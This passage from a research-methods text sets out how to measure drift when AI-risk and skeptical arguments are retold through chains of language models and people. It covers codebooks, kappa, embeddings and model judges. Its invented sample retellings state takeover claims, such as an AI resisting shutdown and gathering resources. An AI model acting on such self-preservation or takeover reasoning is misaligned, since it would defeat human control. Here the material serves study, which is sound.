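The intended audience also affects how a model retells a text. In another experiment in *Lost Before Translation*, 96% of anxious posts about a career change were still mainly anxious after 100 steps between AI agents. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to share the final text with a human reader. After that single step, only 27% were mainly anxious and 55% had become mainly hopeful. If the same shift occurs in warnings about AI, a chain written entirely for other AI agents would not show it. For this reason, none of the four prompts above mentions an AI agent.

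Most chains should use the same prompt at every step, so that a change of task can't explain a change in the rate of drift. A smaller set could follow a more realistic path, such as a summary, then a news paragraph, then an explanation to a friend. Researchers should also try two or three wordings of each prompt, because if "report" and "describe" give opposite results, the difference is an effect of those words.

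A separate set of chains can test whether models keep more qualifiers when explicitly asked to. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty, the share of news sentences whose certainty changed fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instructions also removed most of the bias toward one direction, so that increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

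### Why one model is not enough

A chain of calls to one model resembles one person who retells a story repeatedly and forgets each attempt. A human chain passes through different people, whose habits may partly cancel out. A single-model chain repeats the same habits at every step, so the effects of a small preference for confident wording can accumulate.

Models also differ in whether they tend to raise or lower certainty. On the scientific sentences, three of the models in the table raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did each about equally often. On medical sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the news task, the rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.7 (55.7%) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.8%), but slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%).

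These results are partly compatible with the movement towards moderate certainty in the sweetener chains. Four of the five models made hedged scientific sentences more certain in 50% to 75% of cases and confident ones less certain in 20% to 50%. Both kinds of text moved towards the middle, but the hedged ones did so more often. In five-step chains of scientific paraphrases, most of the change came at the first step, but in medical chains, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one step to 40% after five.

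A study of AI arguments should therefore use current models from at least four developers and report each model's results separately. Suppose that D, the difference between the drift of the risk arguments and that of the skeptical ones, is +0.9 for one model, 0 for another and −0.9 for a third. The average would be zero even though two of the three models treat the two sides differently. At least one model should have openly available weights, so that other researchers can download the same version and repeat the study after the commercial models have changed.

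### When training looks like drift

AI risk is an unusual subject for this kind of study because the language models retelling the arguments are examples of the technology under discussion, and developers have a stake in what their models say about it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk that 1,321 AI researchers had answered. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. The paper also notes that the opinions models express depend on how developers trained them.

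A model's training could affect how arguments change along a chain. A model trained to be even-handed on disputed subjects might add "experts disagree" to both arguments, which would weaken both and leave D near zero. One trained to avoid frightening people might weaken only the risk argument. One trained to treat AI risk as a serious problem might strengthen the risk argument and add objections to the skeptical one. In each case the chain would drift consistently, and readers who rely on that model would receive a changed argument. But the drift would come from one developer's choices and could disappear with the model's next version.

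Some evidence goes against a simple link between a model's opinions and its retellings. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they believed the scientific claims they were rewriting, and found almost no relationship between the models' answers and changes in the claims' certainty. But those claims came from fields such as biology and psychology, where developers have less reason to train models to answer in a particular way than they do on AI risk.

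Two checks can help to separate a trained position on AI from a general habit. The researcher can ask each model, in a separate conversation, how convincing it finds each source text, and see whether models that favor an argument also strengthen it. They can also run the same chains with a matching argument on another subject, such as the version about engineered microbes described earlier. Here are invented changes in strength for two models:

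| | AI risk argument | Microbe argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Model B | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Both models weaken the AI argument by the same amount. Model A weakens the microbe argument almost as much, so it probably tones down warnings in general. Model B's response is specific to AI. That could reflect a deliberate policy or the way people write about AI in its training data, and the chain can't show which. The skeptical argument needs a microbe version too, because a model might defend AI from criticism or play down reassurance about it.

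### Mixing people and models

Many real retellings pass through both people and models. Someone might ask a chatbot to summarize a paper and then tell a friend about it, or write a post that a chatbot later summarizes. Chains that mix people and models can show whether the order in which they retell an argument affects how it changes.

The closest published design comes from creative writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 333 people and a set of AI agents produced 427 stories in chains with separate stages for planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Stories from all-AI chains were rated more creative than those from all-human chains but were more alike. The researchers then put a person into one role in an otherwise AI chain. Human planning made the stories more varied without reducing their creativity, and the variety remained after the later AI stages. Human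 revision also increased variety but reduced creativity.

The experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the task, because the person who planned the story always came first. In a chain of retellings everyone has the same task, so a difference between positions is easier to interpret. A study of AI arguments could compare these five-step chains:

| Chain | Question |
|---|---|
| Five people | How does the argument change without models? |
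| Five model calls | How does it change without people? |
| One person, then four model calls | Do models preserve, repair or exaggerate a person's changes? |
| Four model calls, then one person | What does a person pass on from a text that models have already reworked? |
| Two model calls, one person, two model calls | Does one person move the text away from the models' usual wording, and does the change last? |

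The order of retellers doesn't have to matter. Suppose a person keeps 60% of the units in a text and a model keeps 90%. If neither one's chance of keeping a unit depends on the rest of the text or on what the other would keep, 54% survive in either order. But suppose 54% survive when the person goes first and 66% survive when the model does. Then the person kept 73% of the units in the model's version (0.66 ÷ 0.90), so that version was easier to retell. The reason could be its clearer wording or its shorter length. Giving other people a human-written version with the same length and units would help to distinguish the two.

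The comparison is fair only if people and models work under the same conditions. Both should get the same instruction, and people should be able to see the text while they write, to rule out forgetting. The label on each text should be "This text comes from an earlier stage of the study", because "Another participant wrote this text" would be false in a mixed chain whenever a model wrote it. The researcher should use one model version for all chains in a comparison and run the different orders of people and models over the same days. If the developer retires that version while people are still writing, the affected chains should start again with its replacement.

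## Coding what a retelling keeps, loses, adds and alters

When the chains are finished, coders compare each retelling with the source text and decide what happened to each unit. They work from a codebook, a set of written rules that should lead two coders working separately to the same decision.

The simplest codebooks record only whether each part of the text is still there. Stubbersfield, in *Exercise 4 Instructions*, divides a short text about the formation of Cheddar Gorge into five elements and has students mark each one as present if its gist survives. A sample retelling scores two out of five. It mentions that the limestone was blocked but not that ice blocked it, so that element counts as absent, as if it had been left out entirely. The retelling also ends with a garbled claim about an underground river, which doesn't affect the score. AI risk arguments need finer codes, because changing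 "might" to "will" alters a claim without removing it.

### Dividing the text into units

The usual starting point is propositional analysis, which breaks a text into very small statements called propositions. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, wrote each proposition as a predicate followed by the things it applies to, so "Police harass students" becomes (HARASS, POLICE, STUDENT). One proposition can contain another, and words such as "because" count as predicates too. They found 46 propositions in a paragraph of about 120 words.

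Here is a simplified analysis of one sentence from the matched risk argument: "If these systems become much better than people at strategy and persuasion, their operators would usually be unable to regain control of one with the wrong goals." A number inside the parentheses refers to another proposition.

| Unit | Propositions |
|---|---|
| Condition | 1 (BETTER THAN, SYSTEMS, PEOPLE)<br>2 (MUCH, 1)<br>3 (AT, 1, STRATEGY)<br>4 (AT, 1, PERSUASION)<br>5 (IF, 1, 6) |
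| Premise | 6 (UNABLE, OPERATORS, 7)<br>7 (REGAIN CONTROL, OPERATORS, SYSTEM)<br>8 (HAVE, SYSTEM, GOALS)<br>9 (WRONG, GOALS) |
| Qualifier | 10 (USUALLY, 6) |

The notation records what each qualifier applies to. In the last row, "usually" applies to the claim that the operators cannot regain control. If a reteller writes that the systems are "usually better than people", the original qualifier is lost, even though the word "usually" remains.

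Kintsch and van Dijk report that people with some practice produce nearly identical lists. They concede that the notation is too simple for some logical analyses, so coders should always have the original sentence in front of them.

Coding every proposition would be slow, and many hardly matter. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, found about 270 propositions in each of two creation stories of roughly 850 words. At that rate, each 119-word source text would have about 40. The researcher should therefore merge propositions into larger units, and split a unit only where someone could accept one part and reject the other.

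In the checkpoints argument, as Swoboda and colleagues present it, one premise lists five points at which people could stop a dangerous superintelligence, including by not building it, not giving it weapons and shutting it down. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the four that come after a superintelligence exists, because it could probably outwit the people in charge of them. Coders should treat each checkpoint as a separate unit, since a reader can accept one and reject another. Otherwise, they might count a retelling that says only "we can just switch it off" as keeping the whole premise.

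### Labeling the units

Coders then label each unit by its role in the argument. The examples below paraphrase Carlsmith's arguments for AI risk and the arguments of the skeptics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss.

| Type | Role | Risk example | Skeptical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | What the text asks readers to accept | AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 | People can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI |
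| Premise | A claim that supports the conclusion | There will be strong incentives to build these systems | A superintelligence could become a threat only after several checkpoints |
| Inferential link | Why one claim supports another | Agents will have reason to seek power *because* it helps them reach their goals | *If* people reach a checkpoint, they have a chance to intervene |
| Condition | A circumstance the claim depends on | If people lose control of such agents | If it has access to the right infrastructure |
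| Qualifier | A limit on how certain, likely or general a claim is | "Plausibly" | "Very unlikely" |
| Evidence | An observation or figure | Humans have transformed the planet | The economy is far from fully automated |
| Attribution | Who holds the view | "Some worry that" | "According to Steven Pinker" |
| Analogy | A comparison with something else | Chimpanzees would have been wise to be careful about creating humans | AI needs people as people need plants that produce oxygen |
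| Counter-consideration | A point against the text's own case | Chimpanzees didn't steer human evolution, but people can steer AI development | A superintelligence in control of terrible weapons could kill many people |

These labels adapt the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. As *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) describes it, grounds support a claim, a warrant justifies the step from grounds to claim, and a qualifier limits how firmly anyone should accept the claim. The inferential link in the table is close to Toulmin's warrant.

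Counter-considerations are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the case for the conclusion. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight" and gives several objections to it. A reteller who keeps the comparison but drops the objections makes Carlsmith sound more confident than he is.

### The outcome codes

Coders give each unit in the source text one of the first seven codes below. They use the eighth for material that appears only in the retelling.

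| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The meaning is the same, whatever the wording |
| Weakened | The claim is less certain, less frequent or less severe |
| Strengthened | The claim is more certain, more frequent or more severe |
| Generalized | The claim is about a wider category of people, things, places or times |
| Replaced | A different claim does the same job in the argument |
| Reversed | The retelling contradicts the source |
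| Omitted | Nothing in the retelling corresponds to the unit |
| Added | Nothing in the source corresponds to the new unit |

"Kept" counts towards fidelity, the next five codes count towards the distortion rate, and "omitted" counts towards the loss rate.

Research on eyewitnesses makes a similar distinction between changing a detail and inventing one. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, coders marked a detail as incorrect if it didn't match the film the witness had seen, and as confabulated if the thing described wasn't there at all, such as a hat on a bareheaded person. They called a detail "reminiscent" if the witness left it out of the first interview but mentioned it in the second. A unit in a chain can likewise disappear and come back. Coders don't need a separate code for this, because a computer can find such units by comparing the codes from one step to the next.

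A single unit can change in more than one way. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper that linked fathers' conversations about weight to dieting among adolescents. A report of it warned that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The report widened the group from fathers to parents and turned a correlation into a cause, but the word "could" also made it sound less certain. Coders should record each of these changes but count the unit only once in the distortion rate.

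Most disagreements between coders will involve a few pairs of codes, so the codebook needs a rule for each pair.

| Hard pair | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or generalized | If the new wording names a wider category, the unit is generalized. If it names the same one, the unit is kept. | "Managers" → "bosses" is kept. "Managers" → "people" is generalized. |
| Generalized or strengthened | If the category is the same but the claim covers more of it, the unit is strengthened. | "Most industries" → "all industries" is strengthened. |
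| Strengthened or omitted | A qualifier is strengthened only if a stronger word takes its place. | "Will probably" → "will certainly" is strengthened. "Will probably" → "will" is omitted. |
| Weakened or reversed | If both versions could be true, the unit is weakened. If not, it is reversed. | "Will probably take control" → "might take control" is weakened. "Will probably take control" → "probably won't" is reversed. |
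| Replaced, or omitted and added | If the new claim supports the same step in the argument, it is a replacement. Otherwise coders record one omission and one addition. | A new "unless" in front of the same conclusion is a replacement. |
| Gap filled or new claim | Both are additions. If the claim is on the researcher's list of unstated premises, coders mark it as a filled gap. | "Training sometimes produces the wrong goals" fills a gap in the risk argument. |

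The first rule covers two kinds of generalization, and Wührl and colleagues' definition includes both. One of their examples turns a reduced risk of stroke and diabetes into "has health benefits", which is vaguer but follows from the original. Another extends a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes, which doesn't follow. Coders should record which kind they find. Vagueness is common in chains, and Mesoudi and Whiten showed in an earlier experiment that descriptions of everyday events became more abstract as people passed them on. Overreach, as in the second example, is more serious because it attributes to the original author a claim they never made.

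In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by language models with the original scientific texts. They tested for three specific kinds of overreach: dropping a quantity ("many patients" becomes "patients"), changing past tense to present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Dropping a quantity was the most frequent. In the codebook for AI arguments, a dropped quantity would count as an omitted qualifier, the change of tense as a generalization, and the recommendation as an addition.

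The last rule exists because additions are often harmless. Kintsch and van Dijk had students recall a research report immediately, after one month or after three months. The share of what they wrote that reproduced the report fell from 72% to 48%. Plausible reconstructions and comments about the text made up the difference, and errors never exceeded 1%. A retelling of an AI argument could similarly contain a lot of new material without misleading anyone.

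### One retelling of each argument

Both of these retellings are invented. The first is of the risk argument:

> Big technology companies are trying to build AI that can do long, complicated projects without constant supervision. Nobody has a reliable test for the goals such an AI picks up in training. Whatever those goals are, an AI that plans ahead would have good reason to gather resources and stop people from turning it off. Once AI is much better than people at strategy and persuasion, operators might be unable to regain control of a system with the wrong goals. So advanced AI will probably take control of our future from us permanently, as in *The Terminator*.

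The second is of the skeptical argument:

> Big technology companies are trying to build AI systems that can do long, complicated projects without constant supervision. The firms that use these systems decide what each one can control. Managers take many years to adopt a powerful new technology and trust it with important work. For example, factories took decades to switch to electricity. Since firms can restrict AI and switch it off, they could correct a dangerous mistake before it did too much damage. So unless governments scrap their safety rules, people will probably keep control of advanced AI and of their own future.

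A coder works through each retelling in three passes. In the first, the coder finds the words that correspond to each source unit and marks units with no match as omitted. In the second, the coder chooses a code for every unit that is present. In the third, the coder marks anything in the retelling not yet matched to the source as added.

| Unit | Risk argument | Code | Skeptical argument | Code |
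|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Premise | "step-by-step supervision" → "constant supervision" | Kept | "anyone supervising each step" → "constant supervision" | Kept |
| 2. Premise | "the developers have no dependable test" → "nobody has a reliable test" | Generalized | "the firms that deploy these systems" → "the firms that use it" | Kept |
| 3. Qualifier | "most goals" → "whatever those goals are" | Strengthened | "most industries" → nothing | Omitted |
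| 4. Premise | "switching it off" → "turning it off" | Kept | "have taken many years" → "take many years" | Generalized |
| 5. Condition | "if" → "once" | Strengthened | "if" → "since" | Strengthened |
| 6. Premise | unable to regain control, in nearly the same words | Kept | "before the damage became too great" → "before it did too much damage" | Kept |
| 7. Qualifier | "usually" → "might" | Weakened | "usually" → nothing | Omitted |
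| 8. Condition | "unless the developers find a dependable test" → nothing | Omitted | "unless firms adopt AI much faster" → "unless governments scrap their safety rules" | Replaced |
| 9. Conclusion | "away from humanity for good" → "out of our hands for good" | Kept | "decisions about their own future" → "their own future" | Kept |
| 10. Qualifier | "probably" | Kept | "probably" | Kept |
| New material | The comparison with *The Terminator* | Added | The history of electricity | Added |

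Both retellings keep five of the ten units, so each has a fidelity of 0.50. The risk retelling has a distortion rate of 0.40 and a loss rate of 0.10, while the skeptical retelling has a distortion rate of 0.30 and a loss rate of 0.20.

Some of these decisions are debatable. The source's claim about having no test covers only the developers, whereas "nobody" also covers regulators and outside researchers. A coder who thinks "nobody" is a loose way of saying the same thing would mark the unit as kept, which would raise the fidelity to 0.60. With only ten units, one decision changes the score by ten percentage points. When coders find such a case during training, it is worth adding a rule to the codebook. They should then apply the rule to both arguments and recode any retelling it affects.

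Coders also need to count a mistake only once when a reteller repeats it later in a story, as Berl and colleagues' coders did. If a reteller mistakenly calls the operators "governments" and then uses the word again, coders should mark only the first unit as altered.

### Why links need their own code

A reteller can keep every premise and still lose the argument. Here is another invented retelling of the risk argument:

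> People have four separate worries about AI. Developers have no dependable test for its goals. AI systems would have good reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown. Operators would usually be unable to regain control of a system with the wrong goals. And AI will probably take control of the future permanently.

The retelling keeps the last three premises and the conclusion, but presents the conclusion as one more item on a list. Someone who learned that operators could regain control would cross out the third worry and keep the fourth. In the source text, the same discovery would remove one of the main reasons to believe the conclusion. Retelling the skeptical argument as "four separate reassurances" would likewise lose the links between its premises and its conclusion. Bartlett's participants made a similar change when they dropped the connections between the parts of an argument.

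The links between premises matter a great deal in Carlsmith's argument because each premise builds on the earlier ones. If each has a 60% probability given the ones before it, as in the earlier example, the chance that the first five all hold, ending in permanent disempowerment, is only about 8%. A reader who saw the six premises as separate predictions would think the chance of disempowerment was 60%.

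Critics often attack an argument's inferences rather than its premises. One premise of the Argument from Human Frailty is that people have good reasons to reduce ordinary human failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues find this plausible, but they object to inferring from it that takeover scenarios need few resources of their own, because society could do both. They state that inference as a numbered premise, which makes it easy to code, but most authors leave such steps unstated.

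The matched texts also don't state which premises support the conclusion, so the researcher has to identify these links in advance. Each text has three, from premises 2, 4 and 6 to the conclusion. For each link, coders record whether the retelling presents the premise as a reason for the conclusion. They skip a link if either is missing, so that a lost premise doesn't also count as a lost link. The two longer retellings keep all three links, and the list keeps none. Reporting links separately leaves the ten-unit fidelity score unchanged.

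Coders will sometimes disagree about whether two neighboring sentences imply a "because". A researcher mainly interested in these links should write a second version of each source text that states them with words such as "because" and "so", then compare how often retellings keep the links from each version.

### Fidelity is not quality

The added sentence about electricity improves the skeptical argument because it is accurate and supports the claim that firms adopt technology slowly. But the source doesn't mention electricity, so the sentence still counts as an addition. Similarly, someone who retells the risk argument and explains how training could produce the wrong goals fills a real gap in the argument but makes the retelling less faithful to the source.

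Correcting an overstatement is also a change. If a reteller of the Argument from Human Frailty writes that "most" existential risks from AI depend on human frailty, when the source text says that all of them do, the correct code is "weakened", even though the new claim is easier to defend.

Peters and Chin-Yee also counted any broadening of a scientific conclusion as an error, without judging whether the original conclusion was justified, because a user who asks for a summary wants to know what the text says. Coders of AI arguments should likewise never judge whether a claim is true. Otherwise, a coder who thinks the risk argument is weak might treat a softened retelling as accurate, and one who thinks it is strong might excuse a retelling that overstates it.

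A researcher may also want to know whether retelling makes arguments better or worse. To measure this, people who did not code the retellings should score how well the reasons in each one support its conclusion, without seeing the source text.

### Blind double coding

At least two people should code each retelling independently, without knowing which result the researcher expects, which chain and step the retelling comes from, or whether a person or a model wrote it. The researcher should also shuffle the retellings, because coders often become stricter or more lenient over several weeks. If they worked through the chains from the first step to the last, this change would look like drift in the arguments. The coders in *The Difference between Right and Wrong*, a study of how older and younger adults recall stories, met every week to correct this problem.

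Studies often save money by double coding only a sample. Berl and colleagues had a second researcher recode about 10% of their recordings. In *A Picture is Worth How Many Words?*, one rater coded 96 transcripts of children's story retellings and a second coded 24 of them, after four training sessions. Double coding a sample is reasonable when coders have no stake in the subject. For AI risk arguments, two coders should code every retelling, because comparing their codes also shows whether coders' opinions affect the results.

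Coders can train on real texts such as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which sets its own claims beside Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith writes that "some of this power-seeking" will grow until it disempowers humanity, while the review's version says that "this misaligned power-seeking" leads to that outcome. Coders can practice deciding whether the missing "some of" is an omitted qualifier. The training set should contain as many examples of skeptical arguments as of arguments for AI risk.

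### Measuring agreement

Two coders will agree on some units by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose, for illustration, that they code 100 units as either kept or not kept:

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: kept | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: not kept | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 units, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.80. Each coder marks half the units as kept. If they chose at random, both would choose "kept" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of units and "not kept" for another 25%. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.50.

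κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The coders reached a kappa of 0.6, meaning their agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect. *Children's Perception of Animacy*, which classified children's statements about moving shapes, required a kappa of at least 0.7, and its coders discussed their disagreements when they fell short.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly every unit is kept, as may happen with the first retelling by a good model. Suppose two coders each mark 90 of 100 units as kept, but only 80 of those are the same units. They agree on 80% of the units, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is −0.11. Researchers should report raw agreement as well as kappa, and give both separately for early and late retellings.

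Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 units in the table, alpha is also about 0.60. The differences between the two measures matter in larger studies, because Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both coded everything, while alpha can handle any number of coders and missing codes. Alpha can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. If coders score the strength of an argument from 0 to 10, a disagreement between 6 and 7 should count for less than one between 2 and 9. The eight outcome codes have no such order, so every disagreement about them should count equally.

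Some codes will be much harder to apply than others. Wührl and colleagues recruited people with degrees in relevant fields to label 800 pairs of findings, each a statement from a paper and a news report or tweet about it. In pilot studies, people judged causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism together, and they agreed very little. The researchers then made each a separate task, but the average kappa for the first three was still only about 0.2.

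Such low agreement can make a finding look changed when it wasn't. Wührl and colleagues report that the causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs. But people labeled each finding on its own, so two labels could differ because two people read similar sentences differently. The study combined several people's labels, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Coders of AI arguments should see the source text and the retelling side by side. Researchers should also report agreement for each outcome code and unit type, because in an overall score, high agreement about omitted premises could hide poor agreement about weakened qualifiers. A model judge could apply the same codebook later, but its codes mean little if trained people can't agree on them.

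### Coders with opinions about AI

In the earlier example, the 20 disagreements were evenly split. If coder A had instead marked all 20 units as kept and coder B had marked none of them as kept, coder A's fidelity score would be 0.60 and coder B's 0.40. Kappa would be 0.62, slightly higher than before. Agreement statistics can therefore be good even when one coder is consistently more generous than the other.

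Nearly everyone who understands these arguments has an opinion about them, and it is hard to predict which way that opinion would bias their coding. Someone worried about AI may know the risk argument well and notice every missing condition, or may fill in the missing parts without realizing it.

The researcher should ask potential coders how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then recruit equal numbers of worried and doubtful people. Each retelling should go to one of each. The results might look like this, again with invented figures:

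| Share of units marked as kept | Risk argument | Skeptical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Worried coders | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Doubtful coders | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each group is stricter about the argument it knows best. A study with only worried coders would find that retelling damages risk arguments more, and one with only doubtful coders would find the opposite. Every report should therefore include this table as well as the average.

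Some retellings should also go to two coders who share a view of AI risk. If a worried coder and a doubtful coder agree about as often as two worried coders do, their opinions probably have little effect on the coding. The same coders can also code retellings of the matching arguments about engineered microbes. If the two groups differ on the AI retellings but not on these, their views about AI are the likely cause.

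Hiding the step number from coders only partly works, because later retellings tend to be shorter and coders can guess the step from the length. Mixing in short summaries written directly from the source text makes length a less reliable clue. Including a few exact copies of the source texts, presented as retellings, will show whether any coder marks down a version that changed nothing. At the end, coders should guess the step of several retellings and say what they think the study is testing.

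The two coders will still disagree about some units. In *Children's Perception of Animacy*, the coder who didn't know the study's hypotheses settled any disagreement that remained after discussion. That rule won't work here, because a coder can be unaware of the hypothesis and still have strong views about AI. Discussion may also favor the more confident coder. The fairest solution is to keep both original codes and average them, so that a unit only one coder marks as kept counts as half.

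## Scoring by machine and testing what readers take away

Coding by hand is slow. A study with 100 five-step chains for each argument, ten units per retelling and two coders requires 20,000 decisions. Software can make them far faster, but some automatic measures barely detect the changes that matter most in an argument. Neither people nor software can tell from the text alone what someone will believe after reading it, so researchers also have to ask new readers.

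### Similarity scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. A simpler version, which uses word counts instead of a model's numbers, shows the problem. The sentence "Developers do not know if this system has the wrong goals" has 11 different words. Without "not", it means that the developers do know, and without "if", it implies that the system has the wrong goals. Either deletion leaves a similarity to the original of √(10/11), or about 0.95, and so does deleting "this", which barely changes the meaning.

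Embedding models are much more sophisticated than word counts, but they can also miss changes in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available". A version with "may not be available" had a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 for a version with "may very well be available", which hardly changes the meaning.

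This happens often. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. On average, the models rated the first sentence as closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in only 77% of cases.

Embeddings also handle certainty badly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Extra training changed these scores to 0.39 and 0.85, but it also taught the model to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school". A model trained this way could be even worse at detecting when a retelling drops "probably".

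Similarity scores are still useful for finding retellings that are off topic or checking whether different chains are becoming alike, but they shouldn't be used to measure fidelity.

### Entailment and atomic facts

An entailment model takes two statements and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions shows which way a claim has moved. Here are the correct answers for the source claim "People will probably keep control of AI":

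| Retelling | Does the source imply the retelling? | Does the retelling imply the source? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People might keep control of AI | Yes | No | Weakened |
| People will certainly keep control of AI | No | Yes | Strengthened |
| People probably won't keep control of AI | No, it contradicts it | No, it contradicts it | Reversed |

The pattern for "strengthened" also appears when a reteller drops a condition. "People will keep control" implies "People will keep control unless firms adopt AI very quickly", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first. The codebook counts that change as an omission, so someone still has to check what caused the pattern. Researchers also have to compare the texts unit by unit, because a retelling that omits even one unit no longer implies the whole source text.

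Atomic-fact scoring splits a text into small factual statements and checks each one against a reference. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used it on English documents of 100 to 200 words that language models had translated into other languages and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the statements in each new English version against the original. One news item began with a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had written off a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, the item described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a large rock.

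Accuracy fell slowly in chains through French, German or Dutch and fastest in those through Thai. On a scale where 1 means that the original supports every statement, the score fell to 0.05 after ten rounds in chains that combined two models and four other languages. But the models had only seven to nine billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The prompt and settings also affected accuracy. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

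For AI arguments, the main problem with this score is that it checks only the statements in the retelling, so, like the faithful share, it can be 1 for a one-line retelling that has lost almost the whole argument. The remedy is to check whether each of the source text's ten units appears in the retelling. A person should write those units, because software that splits "If firms can still restrict the systems, they could correct a mistake" into two separate facts may lose the "if".

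### Checking a model judge against people

A model judge can apply the whole codebook. It receives the source text, the retelling and the coding rules, and returns a code for each unit. This method is the most promising of the four, but model judges code clear cases better than subtle ones.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* tested a judge on 160 answers to questions about US federal regulations. Human reviewers had graded each answer as supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. The judge separated good answers from bad ones almost perfectly when answers that either it or the reviewers called partly supported were left out. Cosine similarity did only somewhat better than chance. But the judge chose the same grade as the reviewers for only 69% of the answers. This matters for studying retellings because many changes to an argument, such as a softened qualifier, belong in the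 middle grades.

Certainty may be especially difficult to score. In *Lost in Transmission* (2024), an early version of their study of retold forecasts, Graeber, Noy and Roth had two people and GPT-4 check whether each message mentioned the forecast's reliability. Agreement was 0.61 between the two people and about 0.50 between GPT-4 and each of them. A model newer than GPT-4 may do better, but researchers can't assume that it will.

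To validate a judge, the researcher should:

1. Write and adjust the judge's prompt using practice retellings, then fix the prompt and the model version.
2. Draw a random sample of retellings of each argument, covering every step and both human and model retellers.
3. Have people code the sample under the rules in the codebook, without seeing the judge's codes.
4. Compare the two sets of codes separately for risk and skeptical texts, and for each type of unit.

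Two numbers summarize how the judge compares with people on the code "kept". Sensitivity is the share of units people marked as kept that the judge also marked as kept. Specificity is the share of units people marked as not kept that the judge also marked as not kept. Both calculations require a single yes or no from people for each unit, so where two people disagree, they need to settle on one code.

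The judge's sensitivity to irrelevant features is also worth testing. For judges that choose between two answers, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes measuring the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after someone adds such a feature. For AI arguments, the researcher could add "A famous scientist wrote this" to each retelling. The sentence is new material, but it shouldn't change the codes for the original ten units. If the judge had coded 200 units correctly and now gets 12 of them wrong, the rate is 6%. The researcher should calculate this rate for each side, too.

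### Correcting the judge's errors

Suppose retellers keep exactly half of the units in each argument. The judge's specificity is 90% for both arguments. Its sensitivity is 90% for the risk argument but only 70% for the skeptical one, perhaps because it detects paraphrases of the risk argument more easily.

| | Risk argument | Skeptical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the retold source texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
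| Units really kept | 500 | 500 |
| Kept units that the judge marks as kept | 450 | 350 |
| Other units that the judge marks as kept | 50 | 50 |
| Retention according to the judge | 50% | 40% |

The judge's codes show a gap of 10 percentage points where none exists. Coding more retellings wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same errors. Even its figure for the risk argument is correct only by coincidence, since it missed 50 kept units and wrongly counted 50 others as kept.

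Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true share of units kept, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the share that the judge marks as kept is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the risk argument this is (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. For the skeptical argument it is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, so the false gap between the two disappears.

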